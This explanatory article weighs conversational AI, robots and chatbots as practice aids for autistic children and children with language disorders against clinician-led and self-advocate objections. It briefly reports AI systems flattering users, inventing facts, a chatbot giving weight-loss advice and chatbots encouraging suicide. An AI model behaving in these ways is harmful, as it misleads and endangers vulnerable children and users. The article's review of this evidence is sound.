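# Conversational AI as a social and communication aid for autistic children and children with language disorders

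## Autism, language disorders and the systems offered to children

Conversational AI systems are programs and robots that exchange spoken or written language with a person. Companies and researchers offer them to autistic children and children with language disorders as partners for practising conversation, speech trainers, or devices that help children say what they mean. Most disputes about these systems concern what happens away from the machine, including whether children use skills practised with a robot when they are with classmates, whether they come to depend on the machine, and who decides that a child has improved. People also disagree over whether the systems extend or replace the work of clinicians, meaning the speech-language therapists, psychologists, behaviour analysts and other professionals who assess and treat children.

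### The conditions and their overlaps

Autism is a developmental condition marked by differences in social communication and by focused interests, repetition and sensory differences. *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues) found that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds (3.2%) at 16 sites in the United States had an autism diagnosis or an equivalent entry in their health or school records in 2022. The rate ranged from 0.97% in Laredo, Texas, to 5.31% in California, probably more because of differences in whom clinicians and schools assess than differences between the children. The Northern Irish Department of Health's *Publication of The Prevalence of Autism (including Aspergers Syndrome)* (2026) puts prevalence among schoolchildren at 6.2%, about twice the American figure. The World Health Organization's *Autism* (2025) gives a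 far lower estimate of about 1 in 127 people (0.8%) in 2021, but this is a worldwide average, and prevalence in many poorer countries is unknown.

Autistic children differ in almost every trait that affects how they use conversational AI. Among the autistic eight-year-olds for whom Shaw and colleagues had information on cognitive ability, 39.6% had an intellectual disability. Some robot studies exclude such children. The 2024 review *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* lists a Greek study of 44 autistic children, with an average age of 9.5, that included only those with an IQ above 70.

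Developmental language disorder (DLD) is a lasting difficulty in learning and using language that is not explained by another condition, such as autism or hearing loss. A young child with DLD may be late to join words into sentences, make frequent grammatical errors, and fail to follow instructions they did not understand, which adults can mistake for misbehaviour. *Developmental Language Disorder*, from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD), estimates that about 1 in 14 children in kindergarten have DLD. An English cohort study, the *Surrey Communication and Language in Education Study (SCALES)*, found it in 7.58% of children, or two in an average classroom. Another 2.34% had a language disorder alongside intellectual disability or another diagnosed condition. Among older children, *The prevalence of and potential risk factors for Developmental Language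 Disorder* (Calder, Brennan‐Jones and colleagues, 2022) found DLD in 6.4% of 1,626 Australian ten-year-olds. Estimates vary considerably with the criteria used. The national estimates in *Early Screening for Developmental Language Disorder* range from 2.5% in Finland to 19.7% in Egypt, though most are near 7 or 8%.

Developmental language disorder (DLD) is about twice as common as autism in American figures, but most families of children with DLD never hear the term. *Developmental Language Disorder as a Multidimensional Neurodevelopmental Spectrum*, by McGregor, Goffman and colleagues, cites a sample of 488 children with DLD, of whom only 42.5% had a diagnosis and were receiving services. Other children get the wrong diagnosis. For instance, a child with both DLD and social anxiety can be diagnosed with autism.

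A speech sound disorder is a persistent difficulty in producing speech sounds that makes a child hard to understand. It is distinct from DLD, as McGregor and Hogan point out, although a child may have both. A boy who says "tat" for "cat" in a long, grammatical sentence has trouble with sounds but not with grammar. Prevalence estimates for children aged 4 to 8 range from 2.3% to 24.6%, according to *Characteristics of Speech Sound Development in Preterm‐Born Children*. Many children grow out of it, and *Educational outcomes associated with persistent speech disorder* cites a population study in which 3.6% of eight-year-olds still had it.

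Minimally verbal children have few or no spoken words in daily use, however much they understand. Researchers have not agreed on how few. *Interventions to Promote Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children* (Privitera, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 treatment studies of children aged 2 to 11. Seven set the limit at 20 words, four at 30, and the rest at between 10 and 50. The usual estimate is that 20–30% of autistic people are minimally verbal, but the share changes quickly in early childhood. *Analyzing the genetic profile of autistic children and adolescents* summarises evidence that half or more of autistic children speak little or not at all around age three, and that some 60–80% have developed structural language (grammar, vocabulary and a sound system) by six or seven. Anyone who follows preschoolers through a speech programme without a comparison group can therefore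 mistake ordinary development for a treatment effect.

Speaking little is also poor evidence that a child understands little. Good (2026), in *Exploring the clinical features of minimally verbal autistic children*, argues that some minimally verbal autistic children have trouble planning and starting the movements of speech, so what they say may not reflect the language they know. *Vowel acoustic parameters in speech assessment and rehabilitation* offers some support, with estimates that 25–35% of minimally verbal autistic people show signs of apraxia, a difficulty in planning speech movements.

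Autism and language disorder overlap in verbal children too. Schaeffer, Abd El-Raziq and colleagues (2023), in *Language in autism*, distinguish autistic people with intact grammar and sound structure, those whose grammar or sound structure is impaired, and those who are minimally verbal. There is no firm figure for the size of the second group. Doghadze and Gagoshidze (2026), in *Structural language profiles in children with autism spectrum disorder*, put the rate of language impairment among autistic children at about 65%. Of the two studies that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, one found impairment in 41 of 72 verbal children aged 9 to 14, and the other in 21 of 44 children aged 4 to 14, after another 45 had failed to complete the test. Rates in administrative records are much lower, at 26% at age four and 34% at age eight, according to *Somatic, Psychiatric and Neurodevelopmental Comorbidities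 in People with Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD)*. Both kinds of figure should be treated with some caution, because records miss children who were never tested and tests misjudge children who cannot sit through them.

Two eight-year-olds who "struggle to talk" can need different help. Asked whom he played with at the weekend, an autistic boy with perfect grammar might explain for four minutes how an octopus changes colour. A girl with DLD might answer, "Me and... him with the bike. Him falled." She understands the question but cannot build the sentence. This contrast is typical of what Doghadze and Gagoshidze report for such questions: autistic children more often give answers that do not fit the situation, children with DLD more often make grammatical errors, and both find complex sentences hard. The boy might work on noticing what his listener asked and when to stop. The girl needs to keep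 talking, with time to search for words and an adult who repeats her sentence in its correct form. A chatbot that follows any topic indefinitely encourages the boy to do more of what he already does, and one that replies at the first pause interrupts the girl before she can finish.

### What clinicians do

Applied behaviour analysis (ABA) teaches skills by breaking them into steps and reinforcing chosen behaviour. In its most structured form, the discrete trial, a clinician sits across a table from the child, gives an instruction such as "Show me the cup", and helps if the child hesitates. The clinician rewards a correct response at once with praise or a toy, writes down the result and starts again, perhaps dozens of times in a session.

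Pivotal response treatment applies the same principles in play. The clinician follows the child's interest and uses what the child asks for as the reward. If the child reaches for a toy car, the clinician holds on to it until the child says a word or tries to, then hands it over.

Speech-language therapy varies with a child's age. According to NIDCD, it covers missing grammar, vocabulary and social communication in the early years, and classroom instructions, reading and writing later. A therapist might set up a game in which the child needs the past tense twenty times, and answer each "he falled" with "yes, he fell". For a speech sound disorder, the therapist might have the child listen to and then say word pairs such as "tea" and "key".

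Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the symbols, text and speech devices that supplement or replace a person's speech. The clinician chooses a vocabulary with the family and arranges it on a board or tablet. The clinician then spends much of the session showing the child how to use it, for example by tapping "more" and "bubbles" while saying the words, blowing bubbles, and waiting for the child to tap.

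Clinicians mix these methods, and the best choice depends on the child. Privitera and colleagues describe a comparison of discrete trials with a play-based programme that targets joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. Minimally verbal children who understood more language and already had some joint attention gained more from the play-based programme, while those with broader delays had gained more from discrete trials by the follow-up. A machine that delivers only one of these methods is therefore unlikely to suit every child.

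### From keyboards to language models

In the late 1960s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, at Stanford University, gave non-speaking autistic children a keyboard that produced letters, words and sounds. In 1976 Sylvia Weir and Ricky Emanuel, in Edinburgh, let a seven-year-old autistic boy steer a small floor robot by pressing buttons. *Robots for Autism Therapy*, a review of 304 studies in the journal *Autism Research*, dates robot therapy as a field from 2001. For years researchers mostly ran short, tightly structured sessions in laboratories and clinics, often with a small humanoid robot such as NAO or Kaspar. More recently they have left more autonomous robots with people for days or weeks. Chatbots mostly followed scripts until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and developers began using language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to continue text) to generate what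 toys, robots and practice apps say. As a result, much of the trial evidence on robots comes from machines that could not hold an open conversation.

The systems now on offer differ most in what determines the machine's next words. A scripted robot plays back lines that a person wrote beforehand. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* (Tsapanou, Bouka and colleagues, 2025) reviews a "robot drama" in which two robots acted out scripted scenes to teach autistic children joint attention. In Wizard-of-Oz control, which belongs in the same class, a hidden person operates a robot that appears to act by itself. Maure and Bruno (2025) explain in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* that this is done because the technology is often not ready, and because a human operator may be preferable anyway where safety or blame is at stake. Critics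 reply that the child is really dealing with a person through a robot, and that the method deceives the child. It also limits what a family can conclude from results obtained this way, since the robot they buy will come without the skilled operator.

An autonomous robot senses the child and uses software to choose its actions. In a Yale University study published in 2018, a table-top robot called Jibo ran without an operator in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12. A robot can also be partly autonomous, for example by following a face on its own while a person types what it says.

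Language-model chatbots compose a new reply each time. One of them, Noora, which Stanford researchers built for autistic adolescents and adults, gives users practice in responding with empathy. The same technology drives many companion products, which are chatbots, toys and robots sold for ongoing friendship or company rather than as a course of treatment. One was Moxie, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, whose maker announced in late 2024 that it was closing. A practice app is meant to be used only until the child no longer needs it, but a company that sells a companion gains from continued use.

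AAC devices with AI help a child talk to other people rather than to the machine. QuickPic, an app from researchers at McGill University and Boston Children's Hospital, turns a photograph into a board of related words for the child to tap.

### One spoken turn

Suppose the girl with DLD says "Him falled off the bike" to a robot that runs on a language model. Before the robot answers, her sentence usually passes through six steps.

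1. The microphone picks up the sound, and software judges when she has started and finished. Many systems treat a short silence as the end of a turn, so a child who stops to search for a word loses hers. A brother or a television in the room may enter the conversation as if it were she.
2. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. Recognisers that learned mostly from adults make more errors with children, and a speech sound disorder adds to them. They may also tidy up the grammar. If the text comes out as "He fell off the bike", the mistake that the robot was supposed to help with has vanished.
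3. The language model receives this text, the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions, such as to use short sentences and to repeat a child's errors in correct form. It then writes a reply. The reply may depart from the instructions, contain an invented fact, agree with whatever the child said, or use an idiom that an autistic child takes literally.
4. A safety filter checks the words going in and out. Too strict a filter stops harmless talk about what sharks eat, and the child meets a sudden change of subject with no reason given. Too loose a filter lets frightening or sexual material through. A remark such as "he hurts me" calls for an adult, and blocking it is no help.
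5. A synthetic voice reads the reply aloud. It may speak too fast or stress the wrong word, which matters to a child with DLD who gets one chance to hear the sentence. Some autistic children may find the sound itself unpleasant.
6. The robot moves its head, eyes or arms to go with the words. If it looks at the wrong toy while naming the right one, a lesson in joint attention goes backwards, and the noise of the motors can be more interesting than the lesson.

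Small faults and delays add up over the steps of each turn. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 74% of turns would be free of faults, and a conversation of twenty turns would contain about five faulty ones. A child who hears nothing for two seconds may repeat herself, and the robot then answers the wrong sentence. Some newer systems combine speech recognition, language model and voice in a single model, which shortens the wait but makes it harder for a clinician to find where a mistake arose.

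### What counts as a result

Researchers report several different kinds of benefit. Engagement is how long and how willingly a child attends to and interacts with a system. Mood is how the child feels. *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* lists an Indian study in which 24 autistic children, with an average age of 9.7, spent an hour a day for seven weeks with a robot called KiliRo, and their stress was lower at the end. Performance with the machine is what the child can do while it is there. The same review lists a British study in which eight autistic children aged 6 to 10 touched the robot Kaspar more often gently than harshly. Carry-over is the use of a skill learned with a machine when the child is with people and without the machine. The children who met Kaspar would show carry-over if, for example, they touched a younger brother more gently at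 home.

Tsapanou and colleagues reviewed eight studies with participants aged 5 to 16. In one, the children's joint attention improved while their attention to the robot gradually declined. A child may still be learning after losing some interest in a robot, and close attention to it may not lead to skills he will use elsewhere.

To compare results across studies, researchers convert them into effect sizes. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two groups divided by the usual spread of scores. Say that 18 autistic children practise with a robot and 18 do not, and that an observer then counts how often each child starts a conversation with classmates in an hour. The robot group averages 12, the other group 10, and the usual spread (the standard deviation) is 4. Then

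d = (12 − 10) / 4 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average child in the robot group does better than about 69% of the other group. A version called g corrects for small samples, which lowers the figure here to 0.49. If the children varied twice as much, the same two extra conversations would give a d of only 0.25, so a large effect size can come from an unusually uniform group as well as from a good treatment. The effect size also doesn't show what the observer counted, so a d of 0.5 could reflect more looking at a robot or more talking to classmates, which are different outcomes.

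A single d from a small study is also imprecise. The example has 36 children because that is the average number of autistic children in the studies that Tsapanou and colleagues reviewed. With so few children, the 95% confidence interval around a d of 0.5 runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.2, which includes slight harm, no effect and a very large benefit.

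## The case for AI practice partners and the case for clinician-led use

Few developers of these systems want to do without clinicians. The University of Southern California team that built a home robot, described in USC Viterbi's *Socially Assistive Robot Helps Children with Autism Learn* (2020), stressed that they meant it to add to human therapy, not replace it. Developers disagree with many clinicians and professional bodies about what a child should be allowed to do with a machine when no clinician is directing the work, a question that matters most to families who have no clinician.

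### The argument from practice

Lynn Koegel, a clinical professor at Stanford University whose group built the chatbot Noora, and Brian Scassellati, a computer scientist at Yale University, are prominent advocates of machines as practice partners. Their case can be set out in five steps:

1. Conversation is a skill that improves with practice and feedback.
2. Many families cannot find or afford enough practice with a trained person.
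3. A machine can offer practice that is patient, private and repeatable, at any hour.
4. Children can use with people what they have learned with the machine.
5. Therefore a machine can help children who would otherwise practise too little.

Part of the case for AI practice partners is based on evidence from teaching by people. In Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), Koegel explains that her group had already found that face-to-face work improves social conversation, and wanted to see whether a computer could deliver it. Another argument is that services are hard to get. Dolan's *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (2026) quotes Koegel as saying that many autistic people "lack quality services or don’t receive services at all", and that those who do get face-to-face help may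 pay a great deal for it.

A home robot can add several hours of practice to an autistic child's month. *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018) describes a Yale study in which families of autistic children aged 6 to 12 were asked to use the robot Jibo for half an hour a day for a month. The children averaged about 23 sessions of nearly 28 minutes, which gave each child almost 11 hours of practice. A child who saw a therapist for 45 minutes a week would get a little over three hours in that time. Families called the researchers' helpline only eight times in all, and two of those calls were about a technical fault.

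Practice with these systems is private in the sense that there is no audience. Eran Dvir, whose company Arrows makes a conversation trainer called Skill Coach, argues in Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* that people can practise with it without worrying about social mistakes. A nine-year-old can ask a robot the same question six times without a classmate rolling his eyes. But the Yale system filmed and recorded its sessions, so practice without an audience can still leave a detailed record of the child.

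Koegel's case for AI practice partners gives little support to companion products that chat about anything for as long as a child likes. Noora sets short exercises on particular skills. Koegel told Dolan that it does not hold open-ended conversations and was not meant to replace a friend. She also warned that most commercial apps lack scientific validation and that some may do harm.

### Why a predictable partner might help

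Advocates of robots often add that a machine is easier to deal with than a person because it is more predictable. *Differences in the Optimal Motion of Android Robots* (2022) makes this argument for lifelike robots, describing them as "predictable and lawful systems" that help autistic people focus on what matters in a lesson. The review *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* draws on several theories of autism that give different reasons for the appeal of robots.

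According to social motivation theory, autistic people attend less to other people from early in life, find social contact less rewarding and do less to maintain relationships, so they gain less social experience and their skills develop more slowly. If that is right, a robot that a child enjoys could supply some of the missing experience and make social exchange more rewarding. The benefit would depend on whether the child likes the robot, not on whether the robot is predictable.

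According to social cognition theory, sometimes called the "mindblindness" account, children first have difficulty working out what other people believe and feel, then withdraw because social situations are confusing or painful. A robot's face and body give fewer signals at once than a person's, so children have less to interpret.

Empathizing–systemizing theory builds on this account and most directly supports the claim about predictability. It holds that autistic people find it harder than average to work out what others think and feel but easier to find the rules of a system, and that they prefer systems they can predict. A robot that greets a child with the same words in the same voice every day is a system the child can learn. Many autistic people also find uncertainty hard to bear, which may add to anxiety.

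There is some experimental support for robots that behave predictably and respond to the child. The review describes a study in which a robot never repeated a behaviour in two sessions running, varying its words, intonation and movements. Autistic children looked at the activity less than when the robot was predictable, but other measures of engagement did not differ. The study leaves open whether the children learned more with the predictable robot. In another study, a robot that responded to what the child did drew more social behaviour than one that responded at random.

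The theories that explain autism by low social motivation or difficulty understanding other minds are less well supported. Autistic people report more loneliness than non-autistic people, and some mask their difficulties, which does not fit well with a general lack of social motivation. Some autistic people pass tests of understanding other minds, while people with other conditions fail them. In autistic adults, neither social motivation nor social cognition predicted behaviour in real-life interaction. It is safer to say that a predictable partner suits some autistic children than that autism itself creates a need for one.

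A trial with dogs is also evidence against overstating the importance of predictability. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* (2026) describes a randomised comparison of therapy with a live dog, therapy with a robot dog and no treatment. The live dog, presumably the less predictable of the two, produced larger average gains in emotional attunement and regulation, although some children responded strongly to the robot. A review by Tsapanou and colleagues, covering participants aged 5 to 16, describes what appears to be the same trial, with 65 children who had autism or Down syndrome.

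Language models further weaken the argument from predictability because they compose a new reply each time. Koegel's group kept some predictability by preparing and checking 330 opening statements in advance and letting the model generate only the feedback. None of these theories gives a reason to expect that a child with DLD needs a predictable partner, so the case for using a machine with her rests only on practice and access.

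### The objection that people are not predictable

The best objection to practice partners comes from the same predictability. A child who has learned when a robot will stop talking may still be badly prepared for classmates, who interrupt, change the subject and laugh at the wrong moment. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a consumer robot in the homes of autistic children, makes this point in its title.

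Scassellati accepts much of this. He and his colleagues wrote in 2018 that earlier exploratory studies "held little clinical value", because the effects tended to fade, few researchers had used proper controls and nobody had shown that children applied what they learned when interacting with people. *Robots for Autism Therapy*, his later review with Rebecca Ramnauth and Frederick Shic, still found only limited evidence of lasting benefits outside children's interactions with the robot.

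Picard and Rudovic, in *Intelligent robots could prove to be a boon for autism therapies*, reply that a social robot is like training wheels, which a child will want to drop once she has gained the balance and confidence to go faster with people. The comparison is good, but someone has to withdraw the robot's support, because a machine that stays equally accommodating for a year gives a child no practice with less accommodating partners.

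A caregiver sat in on the Yale robot's sessions. The robot would look at the child, then at something on the screen, then at the caregiver, so that the child might follow its gaze and share the moment with the caregiver. Koegel's group made carry-over to conversation with people its main goal, and in its randomised trial users aged 11 to 35 improved in conversation both with Noora and with a person. The objection is therefore strongest against systems whose makers have neither planned for carry-over nor measured it.

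### The argument from clinical responsibility

Many clinicians would accept most of this and still refuse to let a machine run a child's treatment. Their argument depends on what treatment involves:

1. Treating a child means judging why he struggles, which goals matter and when to change course.
2. Wrong judgements can do harm, so somebody must answer for them.
3. A machine can make such judgements badly while sounding sure, and it cannot answer for them.
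4. Communication with people is both the aim of the treatment and a large part of the method.
5. Therefore a machine may be a tool inside treatment, but it must not assess, set goals or treat alone.

A four-year-old who stops answering a practice app may be bored, may have an ear infection, or may never have understood the questions and until now have guessed well. The Yale robot moved children up a level when they got more than 75% of answers right and down a level when they got fewer than 25% right. That rule is sensible for choosing the next game, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A clinician can check the boy's school bag for a letter from a hearing clinic, or ask his mother whether he has gone quiet at home too.

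Lloyd (2026), in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits*, points out that a chatbot does not answer to a licensing board, a code of ethics or a supervisor, and has no duty to protect anyone. The article, written for the US National Association of Social Workers, is about mental health care, not speech therapy. One of its examples is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association suspended after reports that it had given users weight-loss advice. The same concern about accountability applies to children's speech therapy. If a speech therapist misses signs of abuse in what a child says, someone can question her and a licensing body can stop her practising, but if an app misses them, a parent may have only the company's customer service to contact.

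### What the professional bodies permit, require and refuse

The UK's Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT) has some of the most detailed rules on AI. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) permits therapists to use AI for paperwork, to make and adapt therapy materials, and to help with planning and reflection. It also allows AI tools that support diagnosis, assessment or treatment if they first meet clinical and medical-device standards. Software may analyse a recording of a child's speech, but a therapist has to decide what the analysis means.

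The requirements are stricter where a child is directly involved. Therapists must:

- check every output before they use it;
- seek informed consent where AI directly affects assessment, clinical decisions or the interaction in therapy;
- know that the tools are less accurate with multilingual speakers, with atypical speech and with speech unlike their training data, which is a serious limit in a service for children with speech disorders;
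- keep recordings and transcripts of identifiable children out of any AI tool that their organisation has not approved for secure clinical use.

The Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT) does not allow therapists to delegate responsibility for clinical decisions to AI or to let AI replace human interaction in therapy. It also says that nobody should have to accept an AI tool as a substitute for appropriate help from a therapist. This last rule protects families from health services as much as from technology companies, because a service with a long waiting list has an obvious reason to give a family an app and discharge the child.

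The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) takes a similar position in less detail. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Clinicians in Audiology and Speech-Language Pathology* tells members that AI cannot replace a clinician or an assistant, and that anyone who claims an AI tool works must have evidence. It advises caution because there is still little law or regulation. ASHA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Considerations* requires clinicians to check AI-generated documents for gaps and errors before signing or sharing them. Its examples are a template for a balance-assessment report and a leaflet for families about reading disorders, neither of which involves a child talking to an AI.

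ASHA's *Additional AI Resources and Guidance* leaves decisions to the clinician's professional judgement and ethics where no specific guidance exists. It also refers members to other bodies' guidance, including Speech Pathology Australia's on the ethics of AI in practice.

All these rules bind clinicians, but not companies that sell talking toys or parents who download practice apps. When families use AI therapy apps without a therapist's oversight, RCSLT can at most ask therapists to explain the known limits and risks to them. The social workers have gone further, and Lloyd reports that many of their state chapters have helped bring about laws on AI in mental health care.

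### The child who has no clinician

Requiring a clinician to direct AI practice protects children who have a clinician, but it may leave children on waiting lists with no practice at all. Associations of clinicians also have a conflict of interest when judging whether clinicians can be replaced.

One argument for clinician-led use is that unsupervised AI can leave a child worse off than no AI. RCSLT lists false reassurance among the risks of AI, and a parent who hears from an app that a two-year-old is doing fine may delay a referral the child needs. Catherine Lord, a clinical psychologist in Los Angeles who specialises in autism, told Scientific American that she worries about AI deepening users' isolation when no trained therapist guides its use, though she was speaking mainly of companion apps. In the same article, Koegel also wanted an expert present, although users in the later Noora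 trial practised several days a week on their own schedule.

This reply is persuasive against apps that diagnose or claim to treat, but less so against modest practice. A ten-year-old who spends ten minutes a day learning to ask follow-up questions, for a purpose he and his parents chose, runs little risk of a missed diagnosis. RCSLT itself asks for safeguards in proportion to risk and accepts that AI may improve access where resources are limited. It might be enough for a clinician to set the goal and check progress once a month.

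Koegel's newest project will test how far that tolerance extends. Her group has built an app for young autistic children who are just starting to talk. The app is based on pivotal response treatment and rewards each attempt at a word with a short video. It is meant to support parents during the day, when no clinician is there. Mistakes about a child's needs also do the most harm at this stage, because hearing loss or a speech-planning difficulty can look like a lack of motivation.

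### What would count against each side

Advocates of practice partners have named a test their argument could fail: whether children's gains carry over to people. Scassellati and colleagues had an independent assessor measure children's joint attention with an adult, without the robot and in tasks unlike its games. The children improved over the month with the robot. Thirty days after it left, the nine children in this analysis had kept about half of the average gain, and their scores no longer differed significantly from where they had started. Nine children are too few to settle much. If larger trials found that children improved at interacting with the machine, but improved no more than a comparison group at interacting with people, the argument would fail at its fourth premise, however enthusiastic the children were.

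Clinicians who doubt these tools want stronger evidence than studies have provided so far. In most of the robot research that Tsapanou and colleagues reviewed, the robot was part of structured therapy or teaching. This was also true of the European trials reported in HealthDay's *Robot-Assisted Therapy Beneficial for Children With Autism* (2026), in which children averaging 4.4 years old did as well in clinic sessions with a robot as in conventional treatment. These results support clinician-led use. Lord wants AI for autistic users to pass trials like those for new medicines. *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* (2026) proposes randomised trials at several sites, with varied groups of children and at least six months of follow-up, to distinguish lasting gains from the effects of novelty.

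The same proposal requires that a person be able to override the machine, however well the trials turn out. No result about children's skills could remove this requirement, because it concerns who is accountable for mistakes. Only a change in law or regulation could resolve that question, for instance by holding manufacturers accountable for treatment decisions, as licensing boards do with therapists.

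A trial could still test whether clinical judgement improves the outcome. Researchers would randomly assign children to an app alone, the same app with a clinician who sets goals and reviews progress, or a waiting list. Six months later, an independent assessor would observe them with other children. If the app alone did as well as the supervised app, without more missed diagnoses or other harm, accountability would be the main argument left for clinician-led use. If the app alone did no better than the waiting list, families without a clinician would have little reason to buy it.

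## The case against AI in autism therapy and the case for changing its aims

Advocates of AI practice partners and clinicians who want to supervise these tools agree that a machine can have a place in an autistic child's therapy, and mostly assume that it is the child who should change. Some autistic people reject machines in therapy altogether. Others accept AI but object to using it to make autistic children seem less autistic.

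### The case for keeping machines out

In A4A Ontario's statement *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026), the board of Autistics for Autistics, an organisation led by autistic people, opposes AI chatbots in autism therapy, and AI plush toys and AI friendships generally, because "people need people". The board writes that making friends and coping with a fast, loud society are hard, and that a device with adjustable volume is a tempting escape. It argues that autistic children most need connection with other people, and that therapy should be one place where they get it. If the therapist leaves the room and a talking toy teaches a girl to smile, she loses that contact and may also learn to mistake the toy's company for human connection. The board does value some technology, such as online spaces where autistic people find each other,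 and nothing in the statement opposes speech devices that help a child talk to people.

The moral claim is that children are owed human company, and that nobody should replace it with a machine to save money or win a grant. No trial could refute this, but it counts against AI in therapy only if the machine does replace people, which is a factual question. According to the statement, which names no centre or product, conversational agents now treat children as young as three while the therapist watches monitors in another room, and the programs exist solely to save the owners of therapy centres money. The arrangement is plausible, since it resembles Wizard-of-Oz control, but the claim about motives is too broad. University researchers developed the Yale home robot, for example. The board also points to chatbots that have encouraged desperate people to kill themselves, a danger that applies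 more to open-ended companions than to short exercises.

Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, interviewed Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor and clinical psychologist who has studied people's emotional lives with computers since the late 1970s. Turkle objects to what she calls "pretend empathy". People are wired to treat a voice that says "I" as a person's, so when a chatbot says "I hear you", they respond as if somebody were there, although nobody is and the chatbot does not care what happens to them when they turn away from it. Yet many people tell Turkle that the pretence is enough for them. They then start to find fault with friends and relatives, who are less agreeable than a machine that praises everything they do. She thinks children are most at risk.

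Turkle's moral claim is that care has to come from someone who can care. A friend can be bored, hurt or delighted by what a child does, and a chatbot can't. Even if a trial found that an AI toy made lonely autistic eight-year-olds happier, and that they played with other children as much as before, Turkle could still object that the toy had misled them about something important. She also makes a factual claim, that frictionless company makes people less patient with each other, and a trial could disprove it. In the interview she supports this claim with what people have told her, not with measurements of autistic children. Her argument is strongest against companion products. It is weaker against an exercise that prompts a boy to ask one more question before he changes the subject, because the exercise can do this without giving him the impression that it cares about him.

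### Misunderstanding in both directions

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, used the idea of a "double empathy problem" in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012) to challenge the easy conclusion that a conversation between an autistic and a non-autistic child fails because the autistic child lacks skill. *The social self* quotes his later description of the problem as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)". The breakdown is more likely when the two people differ greatly in outlook. In slides for Autscape, a conference run by autistic people, Milton explained that the problem is double because both people experience it.

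Suppose a girl asks an autistic classmate, "Can you open the window?" He says "Yes" and stays in his seat. She thinks he is being rude, but he thinks he has answered her question. A therapist would usually teach the boy about indirect requests. On Milton's account, a teacher could just as well show the girl that "Please open the window" works better.

Milton based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a small amount of interview research. In 2020, a team led by Catherine Crompton at the University of Edinburgh ran the best-known experiment supporting it, using a version of the game Telephone. One adult heard a story and retold it to a second, who retold it to a third, and so on through a chain of eight. Some chains were all autistic, some were all non-autistic, and some alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved the story as well as the non-autistic ones, while the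 mixed chains lost significantly more of it and their members felt less rapport. The participants were 72 adults, and *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* gives average ages of about 33 to 36 for the three groups.

A chain magnifies small differences in how much of a story each person passes on. If each of eight people passes on 90% of what they hear, about 43% of the story survives, but if each passes on 80%, only 17% does. This also makes the experiment fragile, because one forgetful person near the start reduces what everyone after them hears. The 72 participants formed only nine chains, three of each kind, so the study had closer to nine independent results than 72.

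Other experiments with adults partly support Milton. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, put 143 adults into groups of four to build a tower. Autistic participants felt less rapport when they worked with non-autistic people, but non-autistic participants felt about the same rapport with either group, so the effect was not mutual. *Do you feel me?* summarises research in which non-autistic observers were worse at recognising autistic people's facial expressions than non-autistic people's. That fits Milton's theory, but the finding that autistic observers recognised the autistic expressions just as poorly does not.

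### The 2025 replication

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the chain experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The autistic participants were about 29 on average and the others about 27. The researchers planned 54 chains of six people, six times as many chains as before, and the people in each chain passed on a made-up story and a factual passage. The journal accepted the researchers' plan before they collected the data, so they could not adjust their predictions to suit the results.

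Contrary to the main prediction, mixed chains passed on about as much as the others. The statistical comparison favoured a model that left out who was in the chain, by about 8 to 1 for the story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage. The new study therefore failed to replicate the finding that had made the original study important, though it did confirm that autistic chains do about as well overall as non-autistic ones. Autistic chains lost details of the made-up story slightly faster, but that difference only just reached statistical significance and nobody had predicted it.

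The rapport results did not support the theory either. Among people retelling the material, those in mixed chains rated rapport about 36 points lower on a 500-point scale than those in non-autistic chains, and those in all-autistic chains rated it 33 points lower. Crompton and her colleagues conclude that autistic and non-autistic people each preferred learning from someone in their own group, but their analysis found little difference in rapport between all-autistic and mixed chains. Rapport was somewhat higher when participants knew their partners' diagnoses.

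Crompton and her colleagues suggest that the new participants were more varied, and that differences in age, gender and background may have hidden the effect of autism. Younger autistic participants may also have masked more. Both explanations are possible, but neither was part of the prediction. *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also found no breakdown in mixed chains when 310 adults showed one another how to fold a puzzle into the shape of a dog. This adds less confirmation than it seems to, because the sites, dates and ages indicate that the two studies had largely the same participants.

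University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) told the public that autistic and non-autistic people communicate differently but "just as successful[ly]". That is a fair description of the chains in which autistic people retold a story to one another. But it fits poorly with the double empathy problem, which predicts less success when autistic and non-autistic people communicate with each other. The experiment gives little support to the idea that a mismatch alone causes information to be lost, and no more to the belief that autistic people communicate poorly with everyone. However, retelling a story is far simpler than joining a playground conversation, and the participants were speaking adults with above-average IQs, so neither result can safely be applied to a six-year-old with few words.

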